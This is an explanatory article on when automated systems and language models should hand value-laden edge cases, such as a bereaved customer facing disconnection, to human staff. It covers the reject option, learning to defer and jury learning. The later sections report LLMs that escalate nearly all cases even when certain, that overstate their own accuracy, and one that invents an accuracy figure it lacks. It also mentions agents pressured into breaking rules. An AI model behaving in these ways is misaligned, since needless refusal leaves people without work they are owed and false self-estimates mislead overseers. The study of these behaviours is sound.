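# Escalating value-laden edge cases from automated systems to staff in organisations

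## Why organisations hand some automated decisions back to staff

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to make many decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, which posts stay online and which unpaid bills go to collection. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a member of staff with authority to decide it. Often the reason is mundane, such as a missing document. Staff also sometimes receive value-laden edge cases, in which the system has every fact it needs but the organisation's rules do not settle what should happen, because the right outcome depends on a value judgment. The reviewer is the member of staff who decides such a case or checks a decision the system has already made.

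In 1969 the political scientist Michael Lipsky introduced the term "street-level bureaucracy" for the police officers, judges and teachers who turn official policy into decisions about individual people. An officer who never tickets drivers slightly over the speed limit, for example, has in effect raised the limit. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) extended this account to automated decisions in *Street–Level Algorithms*. They argue mainly that a member of staff who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink the policy before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies a boundary already fixed by its training and can change only afterwards, in response to feedback. This describes the classifiers of 2019 better than current language models, which can reason at length about an odd case before they answer, but that ability does not give them the authority to fill gaps in a policy.

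### How an organisation's values reach the system

A utility's debt-collection system will treat customers decently only to the extent that someone has designed it to. Managers can do this with stated principles, detailed rules, numerical objectives, past decisions, or a combination of these.

A short principle such as "treat customers in difficulty fairly" covers many situations. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes how organisations rank such statements: ethical principles on top, then company policies, departmental procedures and the limits of each role. The higher level prevails in a conflict, but this ranking doesn't help when two principles on the same level conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined the specifications in which AI developers set out how their models should behave.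 The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and put them to twelve leading language models. They found principles that contradict one another and wording too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the models disagreed most.

The same tests showed that model families differ systematically in which values they prioritise. A language model therefore has priorities of a sort, but they come from its developer's training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the annotators and training algorithms that rank a model's outputs have to resolve conflicts between principles themselves. If a company doesn't decide how to resolve such a conflict, someone outside it may already have done so through the model's training, and the answer may change when the company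 switches to another model.

Detailed rules remove much of that latitude. In an example from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a compliance officer instructs a purchasing agent to make purchases over $1,000 only from vendors certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard. Anyone can check whether the agent obeyed. In the experiments, pressure from employees could turn a compliant agent into a rule-breaker, and the reverse, but that is a failure to apply a rule rather than a gap in it. StepChange, a British debt charity, argued in a response to the energy regulator that prescriptive rules give substance to high-level principles and a basis for customers to challenge a supplier. But detailed rules are also rigid. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which draws on Lipsky, observes that public policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals,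 so officials who must follow prespecified rules cannot adapt them to a complex or novel situation.

Organisations give automated systems numerical objectives as targets or as costs. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a language model makes a prediction, estimates the probability that it is correct, and compares the expected cost of acting with that of escalating. The cost figures reflect the organisation's values. At a utility, for example, someone has to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one wrongful disconnection, and any harm not assigned a cost counts as zero. Even published estimates can be disputed. In *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023), Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, restricted the installation of prepayment meters without customers' consent. It put the potential bad debt at £4 to £16 per household per year and called the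 estimates very uncertain, and some suppliers said it had overestimated the benefits.

An organisation can train a system on past staff decisions or have it look up similar cases. These decisions show what staff actually did, including habits that nobody wrote down. However, a record of outcomes alone omits the reasons for them and passes on past prejudice along with good sense. It also has no precedent for new kinds of case. Alkhatib and Bernstein give the example of a moderation algorithm that misclassifies, with high confidence, a post containing a slur absent from its training data.

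### Four kinds of value-laden edge case

In the simplest kind of edge case, the rules don't cover the situation. Facebook prohibited nudity, and in 2008 mothers protested when the company acted against their breastfeeding photographs. Facebook then made an exception for breastfeeding, but each amendment created new edge cases. Alkhatib and Bernstein recount that moderators soon found the exception didn't settle whether a photograph counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast.

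In another kind of case, two rules conflict. British energy suppliers have a statutory right to recover debts and a duty to protect customers in vulnerable situations, and a supplier that fully pursues one aim must give up part of the other. Both aims are legitimate. Ofgem said that if people who can pay do not, other customers end up worse off.

Organisations may also hand a decision back to staff when the rule is clear but its result looks wrong. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) studies front-line staff, such as caseworkers and triage nurses, who override official policy when their professional judgment is that another outcome would be markedly better. In its model, an agent has a default policy and a budget of K overrides to use over T periods. The best strategy is to override when the gain exceeds a threshold, which shifts with the agent's situation. The agent should save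 overrides if very large gains occasionally arise, but it makes sense to use them early and routinely if gains are mostly modest. In the records that Pokharel and Das examined, override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Whether somebody gets an exception may therefore depend partly on the calendar, which is a reason for caution about treating human discretion as the gold standard.

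Finally, staff may disagree about the result even when they read the same rules and the same file. Organisations disagreed in this way in the 2023 consultation on prepayment meters. Suppliers generally thought age was an inappropriate ground for a ban, while many consumer groups wanted more households protected. Ofgem chose to protect households with children under two and people over 75 with no other support in the home. A supplier's debt-recovery and welfare teams could easily disagree in the same way. Sending the case to a single reviewer hides the disagreement, because the outcome then depends on who is on duty.

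A case can belong to more than one kind, but each kind needs a different remedy. If no rule covers the case, the organisation needs a new one. If two rules conflict, it has to decide which takes priority. If a rule gives a result that looks wrong, the organisation has to make an exception or admit that the rule was bad. If staff disagree, better drafting will not settle the matter, and someone with authority over all of them has to choose.

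### Applying rules and making them

Whoever settles one of these cases is, in a small way, making a rule. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from "moral compliance", meaning the upholding of moral rules that others have already adopted. Four of their five experiments compared an AI with a human in the compliance role, and participants responded more favourably to the AI. In the first, intention to buy a company's athletic shoes averaged 4.88 on a seven-point scale when an AI checked the ethics of its sourcing, and 4.53 when an executive did.

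The fifth experiment tested the distinction between applying ethical standards and defining them. The researchers told 302 US residents about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. One group read that the company had committed to external labour standards and needed someone to apply them. The other group read that it had no such standards yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then used a slider to show whether they thought a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 as the strongest preference for the AI. The average rating was 46.9 for applying the standards and 34.5 for defining them.

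Both figures fall below the midpoint. Given how widely the answers spread, 46.9 is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, while 34.5 shows a clear preference for the human. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that people object less to an AI when the rules already exist. It measured public perception and did not test how well either agent would do the job. Nyilasy and colleagues also concede that compliance can involve discretion when rules are ambiguous or conflict, as they do in most of the cases described above. When a system deployed only to apply an organisation's rules decides such a case alone, it starts making rules as well.

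### When every fact is known

Suppose a utility's automated debt-collection system reaches the account of a customer whose husband has just died, and her arrears meet every condition for disconnection. Her bill is at least three months overdue, she owes £200 or more, she has no repayment plan, and the company has tried to reach her ten times and visited once. Ofgem's *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023) sets these conditions for forced prepayment meters, and they are borrowed here for illustration. The system has all of this on file, as well as the death, but these facts don't settle whether the utility should cut off her supply.

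Factual uncertainty is not knowing what is true about a case, such as whether a customer will repay. Value uncertainty is not knowing, or not agreeing on, what the organisation ought to do even when the facts are clear. A rough test is whether one more true fact would settle the disagreement. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes how Michigan's automated unemployment-insurance system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, issuing confident determinations without adequate evidence. Better evidence about who had committed fraud would have settled those cases. It would do little to settle whether to disconnect a bereaved customer, because two managers could agree on every fact in her file and still disagree about what to do.

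Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty differently. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI prescribing, calls uncertainty epistemic when a system has seen too few similar cases and aleatoric when the case itself is ambiguous. Neither term describes the utility's problem. A system trained on ten thousand bereavement files might predict almost perfectly what staff would do, but that would not show whether staff were right. Because the system's confidence would be high, a rule that escalates only low-confidence cases would not escalate this one.

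Real rules often mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about values. Ofgem defines an "Edge Case" as one in which the customer's circumstances are on the boundary of what is "safe and reasonably practicable" and a risk assessment is impossible or inconclusive. An assessment may be impossible because facts are missing, but deciding where the boundary lies is a value judgement. The guidance lists bereavement among the circumstances that need further assessment. The supplier must consider the likely harm and the household's ability to pay, but the guidance does not prescribe the outcome. E.ON Next, a supplier, has a fixed rule for its immediate response. When someone reports a death, it flags the account and at once stops all active debt collection. The same event can therefore be an edge case at one company and routine at another. A utility that copied this rule would still have to decide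 when the pause should end.

### Escalation, deferral, refusal and asking for more information

A system that stops short of disconnecting the customer has several options, with different results. One is to ask for more information. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) uses "assistance gate" for a point at which a system pauses until it gets clarification, confirmation or further input. Under the rule in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), an assistant should look up or verify concrete facts such as order numbers and policies, and ask the user about preferences such as colour or refund destination. Once it has the answer, the system makes the decision itself.

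Asking works well when the organisation knows which variable matters but lacks its value in the present case. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) calls this a "runtime-value gap", using "value" in its mathematical sense. Asking the customer does not solve the utility company's problem. She would presumably prefer to keep her supply, but her preference does not settle what the company owes to her and to the customers who bear the cost of unpaid bills.

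Deferral means that an automated system lets a person's decision replace its own on a given case. In machine learning, "let the expert decide" is one of the system's possible outputs. Escalation requires that the case reach someone with the authority to decide it. Either can happen without the other. A system may defer to an expert who has neither the time nor the authority to decide, and a written policy may escalate every bereavement case to a welfare officer, however confident the system is.

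Refusal means that the system declines to act and does not pass the case to anyone, so no one makes a decision. The bereaved customer's supply stays on, which could seem merciful to her, but her debt keeps growing.

### The five-step cycle and where it breaks

Escalation is a cycle of detecting, referring, deciding, recording and updating. The debt-collection system detects that a death on the account makes disconnection questionable, refers the file to a welfare officer and pauses collection. The officer decides, for example, to suspend collection for three months and then offer a repayment plan, and records the ruling with its facts and reasons. The utility then updates its rules or system so that the ruling can serve as a precedent for the next bereaved customer.

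Any of the five steps can fail, and British Gas's record illustrates failures in all of them. Ofgem's *Decision to Close Investigation into British Gas Prepayment Meter Practices* (2026) concerns processes run by staff and contractors rather than an AI system, but an automated system would need the same steps. The accountancy firm PwC audited a random sample of 383 of the 202,617 customer journeys. British Gas accepted that it had fallen short, and Ofgem announced that the company had agreed to pay £20 million.

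A case that nobody recognises as unusual never enters the queue for review, so checking the queue won't reveal that cases are being missed. Measuring this failure at British Gas took a random sample of cases. In 32 of them, the company could not show that it had adequately tried to identify vulnerable customers.

Referral fails when staff or systems cannot tell which cases to send. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* notes that the instruction "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined. At British Gas, customer service agents enforced default limits on emergency credit for people who were running out of energy. The company had an escalation route that might have allowed exceptions, but the guidance on when and how to use it was unclear. In 2023 it replaced this route with a process that required customers who already owed emergency credit to share their financial data before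 getting more, and normally declined those who refused. Ofgem found that process non-compliant too.

A decision can go wrong even after warning signs have appeared. In 23 sampled cases, the company continued towards forced entry under a court warrant without an adequate risk assessment, despite risk markers on the account. A reviewer may lack time or independence, or may accept whatever the system proposes. Ofgem's 2023 guidance addresses independence by requiring a team or individual separate from debt recovery and installation to assess each case before a forced installation.

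A decision recorded without its reasons is hard to audit and a poor guide for later cases. In a substantial proportion of the sampled cases, PwC could not properly assess whether British Gas had given enough weight to safety, because the records were inadequate.

An organisation fails to update when it learns of a problem and carries on as before. British Gas's management learned of performance deficiencies from an external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021. The company took remedial action each time, but the regulator, Ofgem, judged that the measures were inadequate and the improvements did not last. British Gas took sufficient action only after Ofgem opened its investigation in February 2023.

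## Confidence thresholds: the reject option and learning to defer

A common way to detect cases for referral is to compare the system's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own decision being correct, with a fixed escalation threshold. Cases below the threshold go to a person. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits C. K. Chow with starting the study of such methods in papers of 1957 and 1970. Chow examined the trade-off between how often a classifier makes errors and how often it declines to answer. Machine-learning researchers call declining the "reject option", and in an organisation the rejected cases go to a reviewer.

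### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a utility's system predicts whether a customer will keep up a repayment plan, and acts on the prediction. Let p be its confidence. The system is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Escalating costs the price of a review. If the reviewer always gets the case right, escalating is cheaper when

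(1 − p) × error cost > review cost,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

If a review costs £5 and an error costs £40, the threshold is 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. At p = 0.90, acting costs £4 on average, less than the review, so the system acts. At p = 0.85, acting would cost £6 on average, so the system escalates and saves the company an average of £1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the same rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of a deferral set to c: the system should predict only if its confidence is at least 1 − c.

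The calculation depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of decisions that turn out correct. If the system reports 0.90 on cases where it is right only 80% of the time, the expected cost of acting is £8, and the company loses £3 on average for each such case that the system doesn't escalate. The same applies to a language model that estimates p itself.

The threshold also depends on the £40 cost of an error, and different errors rarely cost the same. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a version with two thresholds, in which the system returns no below the lower one, returns yes above the upper one, and passes on everything in between. Suppose the utility puts a wrongful disconnection at £400 and a wrongly tolerated debt at £40, with reviews still at £5. The system should then disconnect only when the probability that disconnection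 is right is at least 0.9875, and leave the supply on only when it is 0.125 or less, so nearly every case goes to staff. A manager who thinks £400 is too high can remove most cases from the queue by lowering that figure, without changing the written policy.

Some organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and cannot review every case that would justify the £5 cost. They can use selective classification, which limits the share of cases the system may reject instead of setting a cost for each rejection. A team that can handle 200 of the day's 2,000 files reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence. The threshold then changes with the workload, so the system may escalate a file on a quiet day but decide an identical one automatically on a busy day.

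### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule in this simple form assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, escalating costs £5 plus 10% of £40, or £9 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.775, so the case at p = 0.85 should now stay with the system.

If reviewers have the same error rate on every kind of case, their errors only change the cost of a review. A reviewer who is good at some kinds of case and bad at others is harder to deal with. Suppose the utility's reviewers are wrong about 2% of salaried customers and 30% of self-employed ones, whose income is difficult to read from a file. Escalating then costs £5.80 for a salaried customer and £17 for a self-employed one, and the thresholds are 0.855 and 0.575. At p = 0.85 the system should escalate the salaried customer and decide the self-employed one itself, and no single threshold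 can produce both results.

Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", which takes into account the accuracy and bias of the person who would receive the case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind, so a confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising non-pigmented melanoma, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. It should defer more readily on illnesses that the doctor knows well. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

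In Madras and colleagues' formulation of learning to defer, the system's total loss is the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the cases it passes on. The older reject option replaces the human's loss with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent when the human has the same loss on every case, so the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on chest X-rays is consistent with this. They simulated a radiologist who was more accurate on X-rays that showed support devices. Modelling the radiologist gave better results than using the classifier's confidence alone, but the advantage disappeared when they made the radiologist equally accurate on both groups of X-rays.

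Learning to defer needs more data than a threshold. For at least some of the training cases, the organisation needs both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. It should collect those decisions from reviewers who have not seen the system's output, because if reviewers copy the system, their own accuracy cannot be measured.

### The added "defer" output

An ordinary classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. Mozannar and Sontag add a score for "defer", so the repayment system would have three outputs: "will repay", "won't repay" and "defer". A standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so raising one share lowers the others.

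Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrong final decisions, whether the system or the expert made them. That count is computationally hard to optimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity whose minimum leads to the same decisions. For one training case it is

loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, 0 if not] × log(share of "defer").

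The first term is large when the correct answer has a small share, so training raises that share. The second term does the same for "defer", but only on cases that the expert got right. Where the expert was wrong, the second term is zero and the system learns only the correct answer. Where the expert was right, the two terms compete, because the system can get the case right either by answering correctly or by deferring. An optional weight on the first term sets how much training emphasises answering correctly on cases that the expert can already handle. A low weight lets training focus on cases that the expert gets wrong, but the minimum is then no longer guaranteed to give the best decisions.

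With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system learns to defer when the expert is at least as likely as it is to be right about the case. Suppose a customer has a 70% chance of repaying, and the expert is right about such customers 80% of the time. Training drives the shares for repayment, default and deferral towards 0.7/1.8, 0.3/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. Deferral has the largest share, so the case goes to the expert. An organisation that also wants to count the £5 can add it to the expert's expected errors.

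A manager might want to read the expert's accuracy off the model, perhaps to decide where reviewers need training. In theory, dividing the "defer" share by one minus itself gives that accuracy, so a share of 0.444 gives 0.444/0.556, or 0.8. But if the share rises above one half, the result exceeds 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened for 39.4% of test images in a simulation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They proposed a loss that treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Its average calibration error was 3.01%, against 7.58% for the original method with estimates above 1 cut back to 1, and its accuracy was no lower.

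### The hate-speech experiment

Mozannar and Sontag also tested their method on a task closer to an organisation's values, classifying 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They trained a neural network on 60% of the tweets, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with five random splits.

The researchers used simulated experts instead of human moderators. The first had a 90% chance of labelling any tweet correctly. The second had a 75% chance on tweets in African-American English and 90% on the rest, and the third had a 90% chance on tweets in African-American English and 75% on the rest. An existing language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English. The comparison method trained one model to classify tweets and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then used whichever was more confident.

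The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the gap in false positives between the two groups of tweets, in percentage points. A false positive is a harmless tweet that the system flags as hateful or offensive. The classifier alone scored 88.3% (23).

| Simulated expert | Expert alone | Learning to defer | Two separate confidence models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on all tweets | 89.8% (3) | 93.4% (29) | 93.2% (45) |
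| Less accurate on African-American English | 84.3% (7) | 92.9% (37) | 92.4% (41) |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 80.4% (8) | 90.4% (23) | 90.6% (15) |

Every combination of classifier and expert was more accurate than either alone, which is the main argument for dividing the work. The choice between the two methods made little difference, and both came close to a benchmark that used the expert's true error rates.

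The results for false positives are less encouraging. When the expert was equally accurate on all tweets, the two-model method raised the classifier's gap from 23 points to 45, even though the expert's own gap was only 3. With the third expert, the same method reduced it to 15. An organisation therefore can't infer that a combined system is fair because its parts are. Learning to defer had a smaller gap in two of the three settings, but Mozannar and Sontag do not claim a significant improvement on this measure. Their loss function does not include equal treatment. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for unequal error rates to theirs, and someone then has to decide how much accuracy the organisation will give up to make those rates more equal.

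### Several experts, and advice for them

Most organisations have more than one person who could take a case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives each expert a separate "defer" output and a separate cost, which can combine a charge for that expert's errors with a fixed fee. An expensive specialist then receives only the cases where the extra accuracy is worth the money. Mao's 2025 thesis extends this to numerical predictions, such as how much a customer can afford to repay. It also covers a two-stage version in which the organisation keeps its existing classifier and trains only the part that assigns cases, which would suit a company that buys its model from a supplier.

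Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the system choose what extra information the expert receives as well. Both choices come before anyone has seen the information. The best policy finds the cheapest option for each expert, including no advice at all, and then compares the experts. Take a debt specialist who is wrong 15% of the time, and a welfare officer who is wrong 20% of the time from the file alone but 5% with the notes of the customer's calls. Each charges £5, the notes cost £2 to retrieve and an error costs £40. The specialist costs £11 and the officer £13 without the notes, but the officer with the notes costs £9. A system that ranked the two on the bare file would have picked the wrong person. (For simplicity, the notes don't help the specialist.)

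Training these choices together is difficult. Montreuil and colleagues show that the natural approach, multiplying a loss for the expert by a loss for the advice, can pick the wrong expert, because an expensive source of advice counts against its expert even if nobody would use it. Their own method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried on two labelled datasets, one of which involved retrieving passages to check claims.

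### When the correct label is a past ruling

All these methods need correct answers to learn from. The utility can see after a year whether a customer kept to a repayment plan, but no later event will show whether it should have disconnected a bereaved customer. The only labels available for that question are staff decisions in earlier cases, so a system trained on them learns to decide as past staff did.

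The system's confidence is then the probability that past staff would have ruled the same way, and the expert's accuracy is the rate at which today's reviewer agrees with those staff. If a new welfare officer thinks her predecessors were too harsh on bereaved customers and rules more leniently, she will look inaccurate on those cases. A system that has learned to defer will send her fewer of them, because the method is designed to route work away from people who make mistakes and cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate change in judgement.

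The hate-speech experiment has this problem. Its tweets come from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), in which crowd workers labelled each tweet and the majority decided. A majority classed 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but the workers were unanimous on only 1.3%, so at least one worker disagreed with roughly three in four of the "hate speech" labels. The dataset excluded tweets without a majority label, which removed the most disputed cases before Mozannar and Sontag began. Their simulated experts also made errors at random, whereas real moderators may depart from the majority label because they define hate speech differently.

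Suppose six in ten of the utility's welfare officers would suspend collection from the bereaved customer for three months, while four in ten would offer her a repayment plan at once. A system that always recommends suspension matches a randomly chosen officer 60% of the time. Sometimes recommending the repayment plan instead would lower that rate, because a system that recommends suspension with probability a matches with probability 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is highest when a = 1. A larger model or more files won't raise the 60% maximum, because the officers themselves disagree.

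At p = 0.6, Chow's rule sends the case to a reviewer, because acting has an expected cost of £16 (a 40% chance of a £40 error) and a review costs £5. But £5 is the full cost of escalating only if the reviewer always gives the correct answer. If the label is a ruling by another officer from the same pool, a randomly chosen reviewer matches it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Escalating then costs £5 plus 48% of £40, or £24.20, and a system that has learned to defer would keep the case. It would do so whatever the split, because when past and present reviewers come from one pool and read the same file, a single reviewer can predict past rulings no better than the most common ruling does. Taken literally, learning to defer therefore leaves the system to decide the cases on which staff disagree.

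Escalating the case to one officer can still be right, but only because the company has authorised that officer to decide it, not because the answer will be more correct.

Before treating a split as a dispute about values, the organisation should check whether carelessness caused it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) shows that raw disagreement over emotion labels overstates true ambiguity, because some of it is annotation error. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) uses repeat judgments to separate the two. It takes the probability that two annotators disagree about an item and subtracts the probability that one annotator gives a different answer on a second look. In the bereavement case, two officers disagree 48% of the time. If each officer would always repeat their own ruling, the difference is 48 points, and someone has to choose between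 the views. If every officer is torn and rules for suspension six times in ten, the difference is zero, and clearer guidance might be enough.

High confidence can also rest on questionable rulings, for example if staff disconnected bereaved customers for years because the software offered no other option. Good calibration doesn't protect against this, since a confidence of 0.98 would correctly reflect that 98% of past staff would have done the same. The corrections that Madras and colleagues propose for biased reviewers don't help either, because they measure bias against a label taken to be correct. If the biased reviewers supplied that label, their biased rulings are counted as accurate.

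### Predicting disagreement separately from error

The main reply to these objections is to predict separately, for each case, how likely the system is to be wrong about the facts and how much reviewers would disagree about the outcome. If the facts are in doubt, the case can go to one well-informed reviewer or wait for more information. If reviewers would disagree, it should go to a panel or to someone entitled to set policy, even if the system is confident about everything else. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites earlier research that applied a similar idea to data collection, predicting where annotators would disagree and gathering more labels for those items.

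In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a fuller version for toxic comments online. They started from the premise that training a classifier on majority labels hides dissent. Earlier work had measured one toxicity classifier by its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, but 0.73 when the measurement accounted for annotators outside the majority.

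Jury learning predicts how each individual annotator would rate a comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. The training data held 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, and annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time. The operator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The software then draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's vote, and reports the median verdict and the share of juries that reached it.

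The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found in the juries implied by a large existing dataset. This changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. Part of what looks like noise in majority-labelled data is therefore predictable when a model predicts each reviewer's rating separately, and the 60% ceiling applies only to a system that gives one answer for all reviewers.

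To detect contested cases, an organisation should look at the jurors' votes, not the share of juries that agree. In an illustrative output from Gordon and colleagues, 8 of 12 jurors vote "toxic", but 85% of the sampled juries do. Larger juries exaggerate the consensus further and would make the bereavement case look settled. If 60% of the pool leans one way, about 98% of 101-member juries will reach that verdict.

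The approach needs several rulings on the same file, but most organisations record only one, so the utility would have to give a sample of files to several officers independently. Predictions also tend to be worst for the people whose dissent matters most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that the error in predicting an annotator rose with how much that person disagreed with others. A shortage of data on individual annotators was expected to be the problem, but its effect was not statistically significant. There is also no disagreement to predict where past staff all agreed on a questionable practice.

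Choosing the jury's composition is also a value judgment. Gordon and colleagues accept this and want the choice to be explicit. Demographic balance may be a sensible basis for a community's moderation rules. For the utility, it matters more which officers have authority over debt and welfare policy. A simulated vote by those officers can help decide where to send the case, but it does not authorise anything.

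Where the case goes next strongly affects how consistently the company treats its customers. If officers are split 6 to 4 and one is chosen at random for each case, two customers in identical circumstances get different outcomes 48% of the time. A majority vote among three randomly chosen officers only reduces this to about 46%, though a small panel may still be worth convening because its members have to give each other reasons and may change their minds. But if the head of customer welfare rules that collection stops for three months after a death, and the company applies that ruling to later cases, both customers get the same three months.

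## Language models deciding whether to act or escalate

Someone has to set the threshold in Chow's rule. A language model that works through files on its own chooses between acting and escalating even if nobody has given it a threshold, because acting without asking is in effect a decision not to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models and found that each behaved as though it had a threshold of its own.

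### Separating confidence from caution

The researchers used recorded human decisions, so every case had a known answer. In the four main datasets, a model had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. A fifth dataset came from Moral Machine, a survey that asks whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral).

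Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, explained its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a person. The first turn usually included a "signal", a sentence about how accurately a simple statistical model predicted similar cases. For example, the signal for one loan application was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

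A model may escalate because it expects to be wrong, or because it treats even a small risk of error as too high. To help separate these reasons, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recorded how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy, fitted a straight line to the results, and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold. A model with an implicit threshold of 80% escalates more often than not when accuracy is below 80%.

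The researchers then removed the signal to estimate how accurate each model took itself to be. Suppose a model escalates 30% of loan cases both without the signal and when the signal gives an accuracy of 85%. The researchers infer that, without the signal, the model acts as if it will be right 85% of the time, and they compare this with its real accuracy. The method is less reliable for models whose escalation rate did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose, because one escalation rate can then correspond to several levels of accuracy.

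### Thresholds that nobody chose

All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their implicit thresholds, the accuracy at which the fitted escalation rate falls to 50%, ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A model with a threshold above 100% would escalate most cases even if the signal indicated that the prediction was certain to be right.

Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but the larger GPT-5 model had a much lower one (53% against 91%). If predictions are right 85% of the time, GPT-5-mini will mostly act and GPT-5-nano will mostly escalate. A company that switches to another model in the same family could therefore end up with a much shorter or longer review queue, even with the same instructions. For the same reason, these figures may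 not apply to newer models.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy varied too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, and found overconfidence in 201 (66%). The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78% because its errors on different types of case mostly cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on Wikipedia comments.

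An overconfident model could still escalate often. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, yet escalated most cases. An organisation therefore needs to measure both overconfidence and escalation rate for each kind of decision it intends to automate.

### Stating the costs and training the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also let two of the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice that minimises expected cost.

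| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only when it had both. With extra reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less often and acted on cases it should have escalated. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight. These figures are fairly rough because the runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of the usual 250.

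Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on a small set of examples, each of which used the accuracy from the signal to work through the same cost comparison as Chow's rule.

The training examples came from three of the four main datasets, and the penalty for an error was 2 to 50 times the penalty for an escalation. The researchers tested the model on all four datasets, with the penalties worded in three ways. It made the best choice every time in 11 of the 12 settings, including all three that used the film ratings, the dataset left out of training. In the remaining setting, it made the best choice 98.3% of the time.

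When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy fell to about 84% on the two datasets they checked. The model had learned to use a reliable accuracy figure but not to produce one, so it invented a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. The invented figure did little harm when the penalty for an error was very high, because the right choice was the same for a wide range of accuracies. When the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

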